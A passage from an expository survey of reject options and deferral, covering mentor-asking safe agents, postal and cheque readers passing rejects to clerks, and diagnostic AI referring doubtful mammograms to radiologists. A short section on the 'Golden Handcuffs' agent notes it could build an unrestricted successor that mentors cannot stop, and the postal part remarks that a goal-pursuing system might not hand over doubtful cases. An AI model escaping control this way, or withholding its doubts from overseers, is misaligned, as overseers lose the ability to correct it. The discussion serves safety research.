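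They first proved that the task is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

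Two assumptions make the task possible. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, "local generalization", is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. Formally, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of spots on an X-ray in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart.

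The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action in each round. The agent asks the mentor if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took that action. It also asks in some randomly chosen rounds, so that the learning algorithm keeps receiving corrections.

### Why the rate of asking falls

The proof in the 2025 paper is simpler than the earlier one. Suppose each situation is a single number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, L is 1 and the agent will run for 10,000 rounds. Its designers have it ask the mentor in about 1,000 rounds chosen at random, and set the limit of familiarity at a distance of 0.01. The figures below leave out constant factors and logarithms.

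The learning algorithm would propose few wrong actions if it received the mentor's choice in every round, because one policy on its list matches the mentor exactly and each observed mistake counts against the other policies. It receives that choice in only one round in ten, so it makes about ten times as many mistakes, or roughly 10.

Most of the agent's wrong proposals do little harm. If the situation is unfamiliar, the agent asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action instead. If it is familiar, the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a situation at most 0.01 away, so the extra risk is at most 0.01. Ten wrong proposals add at most 0.1 in total.

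Unfamiliar situations add few questions to the 1,000 random ones. When the mentor's answer matches the proposal, every situation within 0.01 becomes familiar for that action, so this can happen only about 100 times per action. The answer differs only when the proposal was wrong, which is rare.

For a longer run, the designers can have the agent ask random questions less often and use a stricter limit for what counts as familiar. Over T rounds, the agent asks roughly T^(3/4) random questions and uses a distance of T^(−1/2) as the limit.

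| Planned rounds | Share of rounds with a question | Limit of familiarity | Wrong proposals | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Both the rate of asking and the total extra risk fall towards zero as the planned run gets longer. The total risk falls because a longer run has stricter settings from the start, since harm done early in a run is never undone.

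As runs get longer, the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor falls much more slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation, because the agent has a far wider range of situations to become familiar with. With ten numbers instead of one, the same formulas imply that the agent asks in about 28 percent of rounds in a run of a trillion rounds, and that the rate would not reach 1 percent until the run had 10⁴⁴ rounds.

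The 2025 paper also extends the result, with the same algorithm, to agents whose actions change the situations they meet later and that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes a separate run, so the loss for a robot in the gorge includes everything the mentor goes on to earn. Roughly, a total extra risk of 0.01 means that the agent's path has at most a 1 percent chance of departing from the mentor's for the worse. The most the agent can lose is the reward for the whole run, so its average loss is at most about 1 percent of that reward. Kosoy had proved a similar guarantee for a finite number of states, but this one allows infinitely many.

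Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It must know the class of policies the mentor might follow, see the whole state of the environment and measure familiarity perfectly. They compare this last requirement to a perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data, which nobody has built. Preparing the list of candidate policies also takes a lot of computation.

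### An override triggered by the agent's own forecast

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) returned to pessimism with a simpler design. "Golden handcuffs" are payments generous enough to keep an employee from leaving. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

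Most of the time, the agent maximises its expected reward. If its forecast of future reward falls to −1 or below, the program hands control to a mentor. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L from now on. Its forecast is then at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so the mentor takes over by the time q reaches 2 / (L + 1). If L is 999, this threshold is a 0.2 percent chance of permanent disaster.

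The program also hands control to a mentor for periods that start at random, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not try itself. The probability of starting a period is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1 million. The periods get longer, but so slowly that mentors control a shrinking share of steps. The expected number of safety overrides has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs.

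Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but a shrinking share of steps. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, they calculated how fast that share shrinks and allowed several mentors. They also proved that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short program could detect unless a mentor has caused it first. Each additional bit in the program doubles the L required, and the limit on safety overrides grows in proportion to L.

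No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable environment. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so if a task required something no mentor could achieve, the agent might never achieve it either. And it could build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

The override resembles some proposals for corrigibility, because the agent usually plans as if nobody would take over. A shutdown button requires someone to notice the problem and press it, whereas here the agent's own forecast triggers the call to the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this to be more robust to unexpected failures.

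### Older rules with a new kind of loss

Kosoy's rule is a version of the agreement rule in which the surviving hypotheses need to agree only that the advisor might take an action, not that the action is best. The Golden Handcuffs override is closer to Chow's rule, since it compares an expected value with a fixed threshold, and it takes less doubt to trigger when the possible loss is larger. Cohen and Hutter's agent combines elements of both rules. A single plausible model can rule out an action, but the agent decides whether to ask by comparing two values. Plaut and colleagues' test for unfamiliar situations is instead a form of distance rejection that measures distance only to cases where the mentor took the same action.

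An agent that falls into a trap loses the reward for every remaining round, so the loss from an error depends on how much time is left, whereas Chow treated it as fixed. If asking forfeits one round's reward and a million rounds remain, the agent should ask, by Chow's formula, unless it is 99.9999 percent sure. An agent that learned nothing from the answers would ask about the same act every time it considered it. Agents with mentors can ask less often because, as in KWIK learning, each answer also helps them in later rounds.

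All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, and the other agents are only about as safe as the people or programs they consult. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task at all. An agent that asks can still benefit from the mentor's good habits when the mentor doesn't recognise a danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a person watching an agent may fail to see that a series of actions is leading to disaster, even if that person would never take those actions. But a mentor who takes over partway through inherits whatever the agent has already done, as Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge, and may have no safe option left.

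## Operating records: mail and cheque readers that passed rejects to clerks

The clerks who handled rejects from mail and cheque readers worked in shifts and could fall behind, unlike the mentor in a safety proof, who answers whenever the agent asks. The clerks' employers kept records of what it cost to pass rejects to them and how well it worked.

### The IBM 1975 and 60 million wage reports

Chow's 1970 paper cites IBM's description of the 1975 Optical Page Reader, which IBM built for the US Social Security Administration, the agency that pays federal pensions. The machine went into service in the summer of 1966 (1975 is its model number). Employers reported each worker's name, social security number and earnings every quarter. The Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* counts about 60 million such entries a quarter from 3.4 million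 employers, who used whatever typewriter, printer or pen they liked.

The machine scanned each character with a spot of light and compared the measurements with stored ones. If it couldn't identify a character at first, it searched other sections of its memory and changed the settings of its decision rule, according to the January 1967 newsletter of the Office of Naval Research. If it still couldn't identify the character, it recorded a substitute symbol and printed a mark beside the line as the page left the scanner. Keypunch operators typed in the passages that the machine set aside because of overtyping or other flaws, along with all the handwritten reports.

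When the machine rejected even one character, a person had to deal with the whole line. If a line has 40 characters and the machine rejects one character in 1,000 at random, about 4 percent of lines will need attention.

Neither account gives a reject rate. According to the newsletter, the machine was expected to read about half of 70 million entries a quarter. According to the agency's later history, it read 18 million out of 60 million. Many of the other 42 million were handwritten and never went to the scanner, so they were not rejects. Keeping difficult documents away from a reader can lower its reject rate without making it a better reader. Even so, the agency expected the machine to do the work of 120 to 140 keypunch operators and save more than $750,000 a year.

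### Neural networks for postcodes and cheques

The mix of documents also affected the reject rate of the 1990 postcode reader. To reach a 1 percent error rate, Le Cun and colleagues had to reject 9 percent of the handwritten digits but only 5.7 percent of the whole test set, which included printed digits.

A post office needs the whole postcode, though. If the network rejected 9 percent of digits independently, it would accept all five digits in only 62 percent of postcodes, and about 5 percent of those accepted postcodes would contain an error. The real figures would probably be better, because a messy writer tends to write several unclear digits on the same envelope.

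In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T built a reader for the amounts on cheques. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes how it combined neural networks for single characters with a statistical model of the whole document, which included a grammar of valid amounts. The system scored many ways of cutting the ink into characters and reading the pieces, then chose the best reading that formed a valid amount. It compared that reading's score with the combined score of all the valid readings to decide whether to reject the cheque. This comparison estimated the posterior probability of the entire amount, so one doubtful digit didn't force a rejection if reading it differently gave no valid amount.

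The character network also had a "rubbish" class for badly formed characters and unknown symbols. Dalitz objected to such a class because designers have no representative sample of the unknown. Here the designers had a partial sample, because every wrong cut through the ink produced another example of a non-character. Those examples would not have prepared the network for other problems, such as a faulty scanner.

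The bank considered the reader worth using only if it read half of the cheques correctly and misread no more than 1 percent, leaving the other 49 percent to human operators. These are shares of all cheques, so about 2 percent of the accepted ones could be wrong. The researchers tested the system on 646 business cheques that it had classed as machine-printed.

| | Read correctly | Rejected | Misread |
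|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's condition | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Previous system | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The new system sent about 90 fewer of these 646 cheques to operators than its predecessor, with the same 1 percent error rate. Adjusting the old system's threshold could not have achieved that. The researchers credited a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar and a design that was easier to test and tune. One percent of 646 is only six or seven cheques, so the true error rate could plausibly have been from about 0.3 to 2 percent. Personal cheques, which are mostly handwritten, were much harder to read, but the system was among the first to meet the bank's condition on a realistic mixture of both kinds. Several American banks began using it in June 1996.

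### What happened to a rejected letter

The US Postal Service sent images of its rejects to clerks in other cities. USPS's *Remote Computer Reading* (1991) and later planning documents describe the process. A fast optical reader first rejected any address it couldn't read within about 180 milliseconds. The equipment saved an image of the address and printed an identifying barcode on the back of the letter, which then went into storage. A slower computer then tried to read the image, using methods better suited to handwriting.

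If the slower computer also failed, the image went over telephone lines to a remote encoding centre, where a clerk typed enough of the address for the system to find the right delivery code. A sorting machine then read the mark on the back of the letter, retrieved the code and printed it as a barcode on the front, so that machines could sort the letter from then on.

This arrangement kept the clerk's delay from holding up the sorting line. USPS published an account by one clerk, or "keyer", who put the usual speed at about 900 images an hour, or four seconds per image, which is more than 20 times the fast reader's limit. A sorting machine that waited for the clerk after each reject would have stood idle for much of the day. Storing the letters solved the problem because a short delay matters little for mail. A robot that stops in traffic to ask for help doesn't have this option, because it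 can't set the traffic aside while it waits for an answer.

The slower computer could also pass on a partial answer. In tests, the better models finished at least 14 percent of the images they received and supplied part of the address for more than 46 percent, which left the clerk less to type. USPS calculated that the finished and partial addresses together would reduce keying by at least a quarter. Chow's machine could only name a character or reject it.

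### From 55 centres to one

Contractors ran the earliest keying sites, which opened in 1991. Postal unions challenged the plan to contract out all the work, and the dispute delayed the programme. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that remote keying produced 3 billion barcoded letters in 1993 instead of the expected 13 billion. USPS agreed in November 1993 to use its own employees.

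The US Postal Service opened a keying centre in Salt Lake City in 1994. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2016), people expected it to operate for ten years. Within three years there were 55 centres, and in 1997 their staff processed 19 billion images, or about 52 million a day. The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, reports about 32,000 keyers at one time.

USPS began closing the centres in 1999. USPS's *Chapter 2*, on operations in 2002, reports that 20 remained. USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* announced closures that would leave two, and since 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre has remained. In April 2024, that centre had more than 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, about 4 percent of the 1997 average.

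USPS attributes the decline to better reading machines and to a large fall in handwritten letters. Its machines could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and about 99 percent in 2024. With unchanged mail, that improvement alone would have cut rejects at least fiftyfold. But the number of images fell only about 23-fold, even though people sent fewer handwritten letters.

New work probably explains part of the gap. The centres began to take images of large envelopes in 2002, with parcels to follow, and Salt Lake City took over difficult jobs such as change-of-address mail. The 99 percent figure may also be an average over plants or types of mail that differ widely. CBS News' *When the USPS can’t decipher bad handwriting* quotes a manager at a Utah plant where about 75,000 of 3 million pieces a day, or 2.5 percent, needed the centre's help.

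### The price of a reject

Chow's rule takes the cost of a rejection as given, but USPS had to negotiate it. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995) compared the cost of keying at contractors' sites and at the postal service's own centres over 36 weeks. Contractors cost $26.61 per 1,000 images and the in-house centres $28.18. Most of the in-house staff were temporary employees on lower pay. GAO estimated that if they had all been career employees, in-house keying would have cost 44 percent more than contracting out, or about $38 per 1,000 images.

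Suppose a misrouted letter costs 50 cents more than a correctly sorted one, and keying is the only cost of a reject. At the contractors' price, the machine should reject an address when its chance of error exceeds 5.3 percent. With an all-career staff, the limit would be 7.7 percent, so whether the machine should reject some addresses would depend on a labour agreement.

In 1992, USPS considered doing without clerks. It estimated that a system for 22 plants would earn a return of 35.4 percent with contract keyers, but only 15 percent if the slower computers worked alone. The computers could encode slightly more than half of the images, and mostly only to the five-digit postcode, which left the final sorting to people. The planners also noted that clerks could catch and correct most of the computers' mistakes.

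Reducing the number of rejects was still worth paying for. In 1994, USPS proposed buying 29 of the slower computers for $9.4 million. It expected them to save at least 2.4 million hours of keying annually after their first year in use.

### How many clerks, and for how long

GAO reported plans for up to 75 centres, which would eventually handle 23 billion images a year. At 750 images an hour, this would take at least 17,000 full-time keyers, not counting supervisors or maintenance staff. Without the slower computers, the centres would have had to handle 31 billion images a year, which would have required nearly 6,000 more keyers at the same speed.

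Annual totals don't show how the workload varied from hour to hour. When plants sent too few images, keyers sat idle on full pay. Contractors could change their staffing at two hours' notice, and USPS could send its temporary employees home without warning, but not its career employees. An extra reject therefore costs almost nothing in wages when keyers are idle, and more when images are queuing. A threshold that rose and fell with the queue would account for this, but the measures GAO describes all adjust the number of keyers instead.

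Rejects can also become more expensive as they become rarer. Some unreadable mail is sorted by hand, although the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Manual Mail Processing Efficiency* notes that staff must first run rejected pieces through the machines again. From 2014 to 2019, the number of pieces handled manually per work hour fell by 21 percent because USPS cut work hours more slowly than mail volume fell. A cost estimate from a busy year would have been too low a few years later, and a threshold based on it would have rejected too many doubtful addresses.

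### Who pays for an undetected error

Whoever employs the clerks pays for each reject, but a misreading may harm someone else. A wrong digit in a wage report could credit a worker's earnings to a stranger and go unnoticed until the worker retired. A misrouted letter reaches its recipient late, and another post office has to sort it again. A manager who is responsible only for keying costs therefore has a reason to accept too many doubtful readings.

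GAO found a similar problem with partial barcodes. Keyers could enter them faster than full ones, which made a centre look more productive, but other staff then had to sort the letters at greater expense. USPS had no data on how many images received full or partial barcodes, so nobody could correct the productivity figures for this.

There was even less information on the clerks' mistakes. USPS measured errors at contractors' sites, but at the time of GAO's review it did not yet do so at its own. The laboratory figures have a related weakness, because researchers count an error whenever the machine disagrees with a person's recorded answer. Le Cun and colleagues found that about a quarter of their network's errors, or about 23 of the 92, came from wrong labels, and that some of the other images were ambiguous even to people. A clerk might have misread those images too, but using a reject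 rate alone assumes that every rejected case is resolved correctly.

Clerks may also have reasons to hide their doubts. Contractors could earn a bonus for exceeding 650 images an hour and paid penalties for falling below 640, so their keyers had a reason to guess at illegible addresses. USPS countered this with financial penalties for inaccurate work, which required it to check contractors' accuracy. The reading machines needed no such penalties because they weren't rewarded for keeping letters from clerks. Their decades of routine rejections are therefore not evidence that a system trained to pursue a goal would hand over its doubtful cases as readily.

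## Clinical studies: diagnostic systems that refer doubtful cases to doctors

Hospitals can't assume that doctors are right about the cases referred to them, whereas postal engineers usually counted a clerk's reading of a rejected address as correct. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German screening programme, which detected only about 70 to 72 percent of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women whose cancers were found between screenings. With hindsight, the radiologists could see signs of cancer in the images of 37 of these women. A system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor may therefore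 replace its own errors with the doctor's.

### Cases of doubt

By the early 1970s, statisticians were calling rejected cases "cases of doubt". Hermans, Habbema and van der Burgt used the term in *Cases of doubt in allocation problems, k populations* (1973) and in a 1974 *Biometrika* paper, "Cases of doubt in allocation problems". Habbema, Hermans and Kemme explain what an allocation problem is in *Het ALLOC pakket voor verdelingsvrije Discriminant Analyse*, a Dutch description of a computer program. The statistician has several populations, a sample of known members from each, and the same set of measurements for every member. In diagnosis, the populations might be diseases and the measurements blood tests. The program uses the samples to estimate how the measurements are distributed in each population, without assuming a particular shape, such as a bell curve. This is Chow's classification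 problem, except that the designer has examples instead of known probabilities.

It is uncertain whether the three drew on Chow. They could have read his second paper, which had been in print for three years by 1973. They wrote of "doubt" and "allocation" where he wrote of "rejects" and "recognition", but statisticians might well have put a borrowed idea in their own field's words. They could also have reached the idea through statistical decision theory, as Chow did.

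### When the doctor is more likely to be right

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection. Learning to defer replaces this penalty with an estimate of how likely a particular person is to be right about the case. David Madras and colleagues introduced the approach under that name in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule when all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert adds no penalty. Under that rule, the model should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

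Suppose a hospital has four types of scan, with 100 of each. The doctor is wrong about 20 percent of the 400 scans, so a designer who uses Chow's rule might set the reject cost at a fifth of the cost of an error. The model then refers every scan on which it is less than 80 percent sure.

| Type of scan | Model right | Doctor right | Who decides under Chow's rule | Who decides under learning to defer |
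|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | Model | Doctor |
| B | 70% | 55% | Doctor | Model |
| C | 70% | 85% | Doctor | Doctor |
| D | 95% | 83% | Model | Model |

Both rules send 200 scans to the doctor, but Chow's rule leads to 70 errors on average, while learning to defer leads to 53. Chow's rule treats types B and C alike because the model is equally unsure about them, even though the doctor is worse than the model at type B. It also leaves type A scans to the model because the model is confident about them, even though the doctor is even more accurate.

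If the doctor were equally reliable on every scan, the two rules would be identical. If we also count the doctor's time, and treat reading a scan as one twentieth as bad as an error, the model should keep type A scans, because the doctor's advantage on them is only two percentage points.

To train such a model, the designer needs the scan, the true diagnosis and the doctor's answer for each example. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary classifier, for deferring, and training strengthens that output only on examples the doctor got right. Suppose the model has a 70 percent chance of being right about a scan and the doctor has a 90 percent chance. After ideal training, the output for the model's diagnosis would be 0.37 and the output for deferring 0.47 (the two chances, each divided by 1.9), so the model would defer. The doctor may do better because of information the model lacks,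 such as the patient's history, but the model can still learn that the doctor tends to be right about scans of that kind.

Training the classifier together with the rule for deferring can also make a simple model more useful. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A classifier that can draw only a straight line, trained on its own, would fit one line to both groups and do badly on both. Trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

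Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this method can give impossible probabilities. A hospital can calculate how likely the doctor is to be right by dividing the deferring output by one minus itself. An output of 0.47 gives about 90 percent, but nothing in practice stops the output from rising above 0.5, and an output of 0.6 would give 150 percent. In a test on photographs with a simulated expert, 39.4 percent of the images produced impossible values. Verma and Nalisnick instead trained a separate yes-or-no output to predict whether the expert would be right. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the earlier method with its impossible values capped at 100 percent.

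Both methods learn the habits of the doctors in the training data. They would need to divide the cases differently for a new doctor with different strengths, but the hospital might have few examples of that doctor's work.

### Simulations on past cases

The easiest way to test a referral system is to run it on old images for which researchers know both the doctors' answers and the outcome. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, is designed for such records. It uses the confidence scores of an existing diagnostic model to learn when the hospital should rely on the model and when it should rely on doctors. For example, if the model was right about 70 percent of past cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and doctors were right about 85 percent of them, new cases with those scores should go to a doctor. CoDoC takes the doctors' errors into account only by score,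 so if scan types B and C from the table received the same score, it would treat them the same way.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at the early stages. A system that divided the scans between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 74 to 92 percent. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* described a simpler arrangement in 2019. A model diagnosed just over half of the chest X-rays in a pneumonia test and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. Together they were more accurate than either alone.

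Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these simulations in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They tested an approach they called decision referral, using software from the Berlin company Vara, which funded the study. The software gave each examination a score from 0 to 1. It classified examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. It referred the rest to a radiologist, whose original decision the researchers took from the records. They compared the result with the decisions of a single radiologist who had read every examination.

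They used 82,851 examinations from two German centres that had supplied no training data.

| Who decided | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Software, with the middle cases left to the radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software performed worse than the radiologists overall but better on the cases it was confident about, so the combination performed better than either alone. The software correctly classified 63 percent of the examinations as normal without anyone reading them. Leibig and colleagues chose the two thresholds based on the combined performance of software and radiologists on a separate set of images. The radiologists' errors therefore influenced the thresholds, but the software did not estimate how well a radiologist would do on a particular case.

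The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept all of the software's confident answers, including the wrong ones. In real use, they could correct some of its mistakes but also overrule it when it was right.

The records also contained only cancers that screening had detected, which made the radiologists look better than they are, because the software could get no credit for finding a cancer that both of them had missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study from March 2026, followed women for 39 months and so included cancers that came to light later. The first radiologist to read the images found 43.7 percent of cancers, and Google's software found 54.1 percent. The researchers then ran the software on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset its thresholds because the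 new images differed from the old ones. A simulation that is accurate for past images can therefore still recommend the wrong threshold for future ones.

### Observation in German screening centres

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening centres between July 2021 and February 2023, tested a later version of Vara's software in ordinary practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Each radiologist could choose whether to use the software for a particular examination.

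The software settled no cases by itself. Of the examinations that at least one radiologist read using the software, it tagged 59.4 percent as normal, but radiologists still read these. It judged 1.5 percent highly suspicious, and showed a warning only if the radiologist had already judged the examination normal. It gave no opinion on the other 39 percent.

Eisemann and colleagues compared these 260,739 women with 201,079 whose radiologists had both worked without the software. With the software, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (plausible range 5.7 to 30.8 percent). The recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

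These estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used the new software for the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the new one at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left a larger share of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and instead compared examinations that had received the same tag, giving most weight to pairs of radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. Before this correction, the cancer detection rate was only about 8 percent higher with the software, and the recall rate was 16 percent higher instead of slightly lower. The corrected figures were similar when the researchers varied their method, but no correction can account for unrecorded reasons for choosing the software.

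The warnings provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists dismissed the other 1,156, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

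Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 women from this group. Each cancer found took about 15,000 readings and 94 recalls of women without cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these examinations. Compared with screening without the software, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher and recalls 15 percent lower.

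By Chow's reasoning, the software should decide such cases without a radiologist if missing one cancer is less bad than all those readings and false alarms. But the figures are averages, and the examinations closest to the threshold carry more risk than the rest, so a stricter threshold might still be better. The 20 cancers are a minimum, because radiologists who had seen the "normal" tag may have overlooked others.

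More than half of the estimated increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites either to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Radiologists therefore could not reserve the software for the easy cases.

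Here too, the software did not decide any case by itself. It scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the images themselves.

In screening, giving a second reader to the most suspicious cases is nearly the same as giving one to the most doubtful cases. For most women, the software could rule out cancer with near certainty, and a high score meant more doubt. It gave 3,800 examinations a score of 10, and even if these had included all 338 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group, fewer than one in ten would have involved cancer.

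The first four rows below come from Hernström and colleagues. The last comes from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the woman's next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

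| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using the software found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened and did 44 percent fewer readings, with almost no change in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than PRAIM's because the two groups differed only by chance before the software was used.

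The result for interval cancers is less clear. The trial was designed to show that their rate was no more than 20 percent higher with AI, and it narrowly did so. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that the software reduced later diagnoses by 12 percent.

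By these rates, the AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the other group about 93. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure how many were of each kind, or whether fewer women died.

The trial tested the choice of one or two readers, the scores and the marks on the images together, so it can't show which of them produced the benefit. A hospital that adopted only the rule for assigning readers might get a different result.

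### Leaving the low-risk images unread

Neither PRAIM nor MASAI tested a reject option in the strict sense, because a doctor read every examination. The software decided no cases alone, so its coverage, as the term is used for postcode readers, was zero.

A Spanish trial called AITIC, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, let the software decide some cases on its own. The trial included 31,301 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Under the AI strategy, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and classified those scoring 1 to 7, about 70 percent of the total, as normal without a radiologist (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The researchers compared this strategy with reading by two radiologists without AI.

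The strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the summary in the Institut national du cancer's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic* (2026). But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, which was more than the trial's design allowed. In PRAIM's simulation, by contrast, recalls fell by 15 percent when radiologists didn't read the examinations tagged as normal. The trials used different software and thresholds, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to rely on a simulated recall rate.

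The share of cases that software can settle also depends on who the patients are. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, found that AI alone settled between 15 and 99.8 percent of chest X-rays, depending on the study, with an average of 42.3 percent. Much of the variation came from whether studies covered the general population or hospital patients, who are more likely to be ill. The mix of typed and handwritten documents had similarly affected the share that reading machines could settle.

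### How a machine's opinion changes a doctor's

Doctors in these studies often saw the software's assessment of the case, which can change their judgement. A clerk who receives a rejected envelope, by contrast, learns only that the machine couldn't read it.

MASAI's designers wanted the software's risk score to influence radiologists, who could see it before they read the images. According to Hernström and colleagues, the aim was a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk cases and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 percent of these women, so they did not simply follow the software.

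PRAIM's designers were more worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, so the software withheld its warning until the radiologist had made a decision. But its "normal" tags were visible from the start. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning. The tagged examinations may have been easier to read, or the tag may have made radiologists less careful. The researchers could not tell which, because they could not measure reading times without the software.

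Controlled experiments show that wrong advice from software can make doctors less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the software gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors despite their training in how such systems work. Doctors may also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial of written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, but doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent, about the same as the 74 percent scored by those who could not.

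These findings complicate learning to defer, which estimates a doctor's reliability from past answers. If the doctor gave those answers without seeing the software's opinion, they may not predict well how reliable the doctor will be after seeing it. Hiding the opinion on referred cases, as Leibig and colleagues proposed, removes part of the problem. But the doctor still knows that the software found the case difficult, and sees fewer easy cases. In PRAIM, about 16 in every 1,000 examinations without a "normal" tag involved cancer, compared with 6 in 1,000 overall.

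Doctors' skills may also change over time. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI routinely, the share of their unassisted examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study only compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused the fall, and Sánchez treats it only as a warning sign. But a loss of that size could change who should read a scan. If the doctor's accuracy on type C scans in the earlier example fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 85 to 67 percent, and the model, at 70 percent, should stop referring them.

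## Tests of language models that may decline or ask

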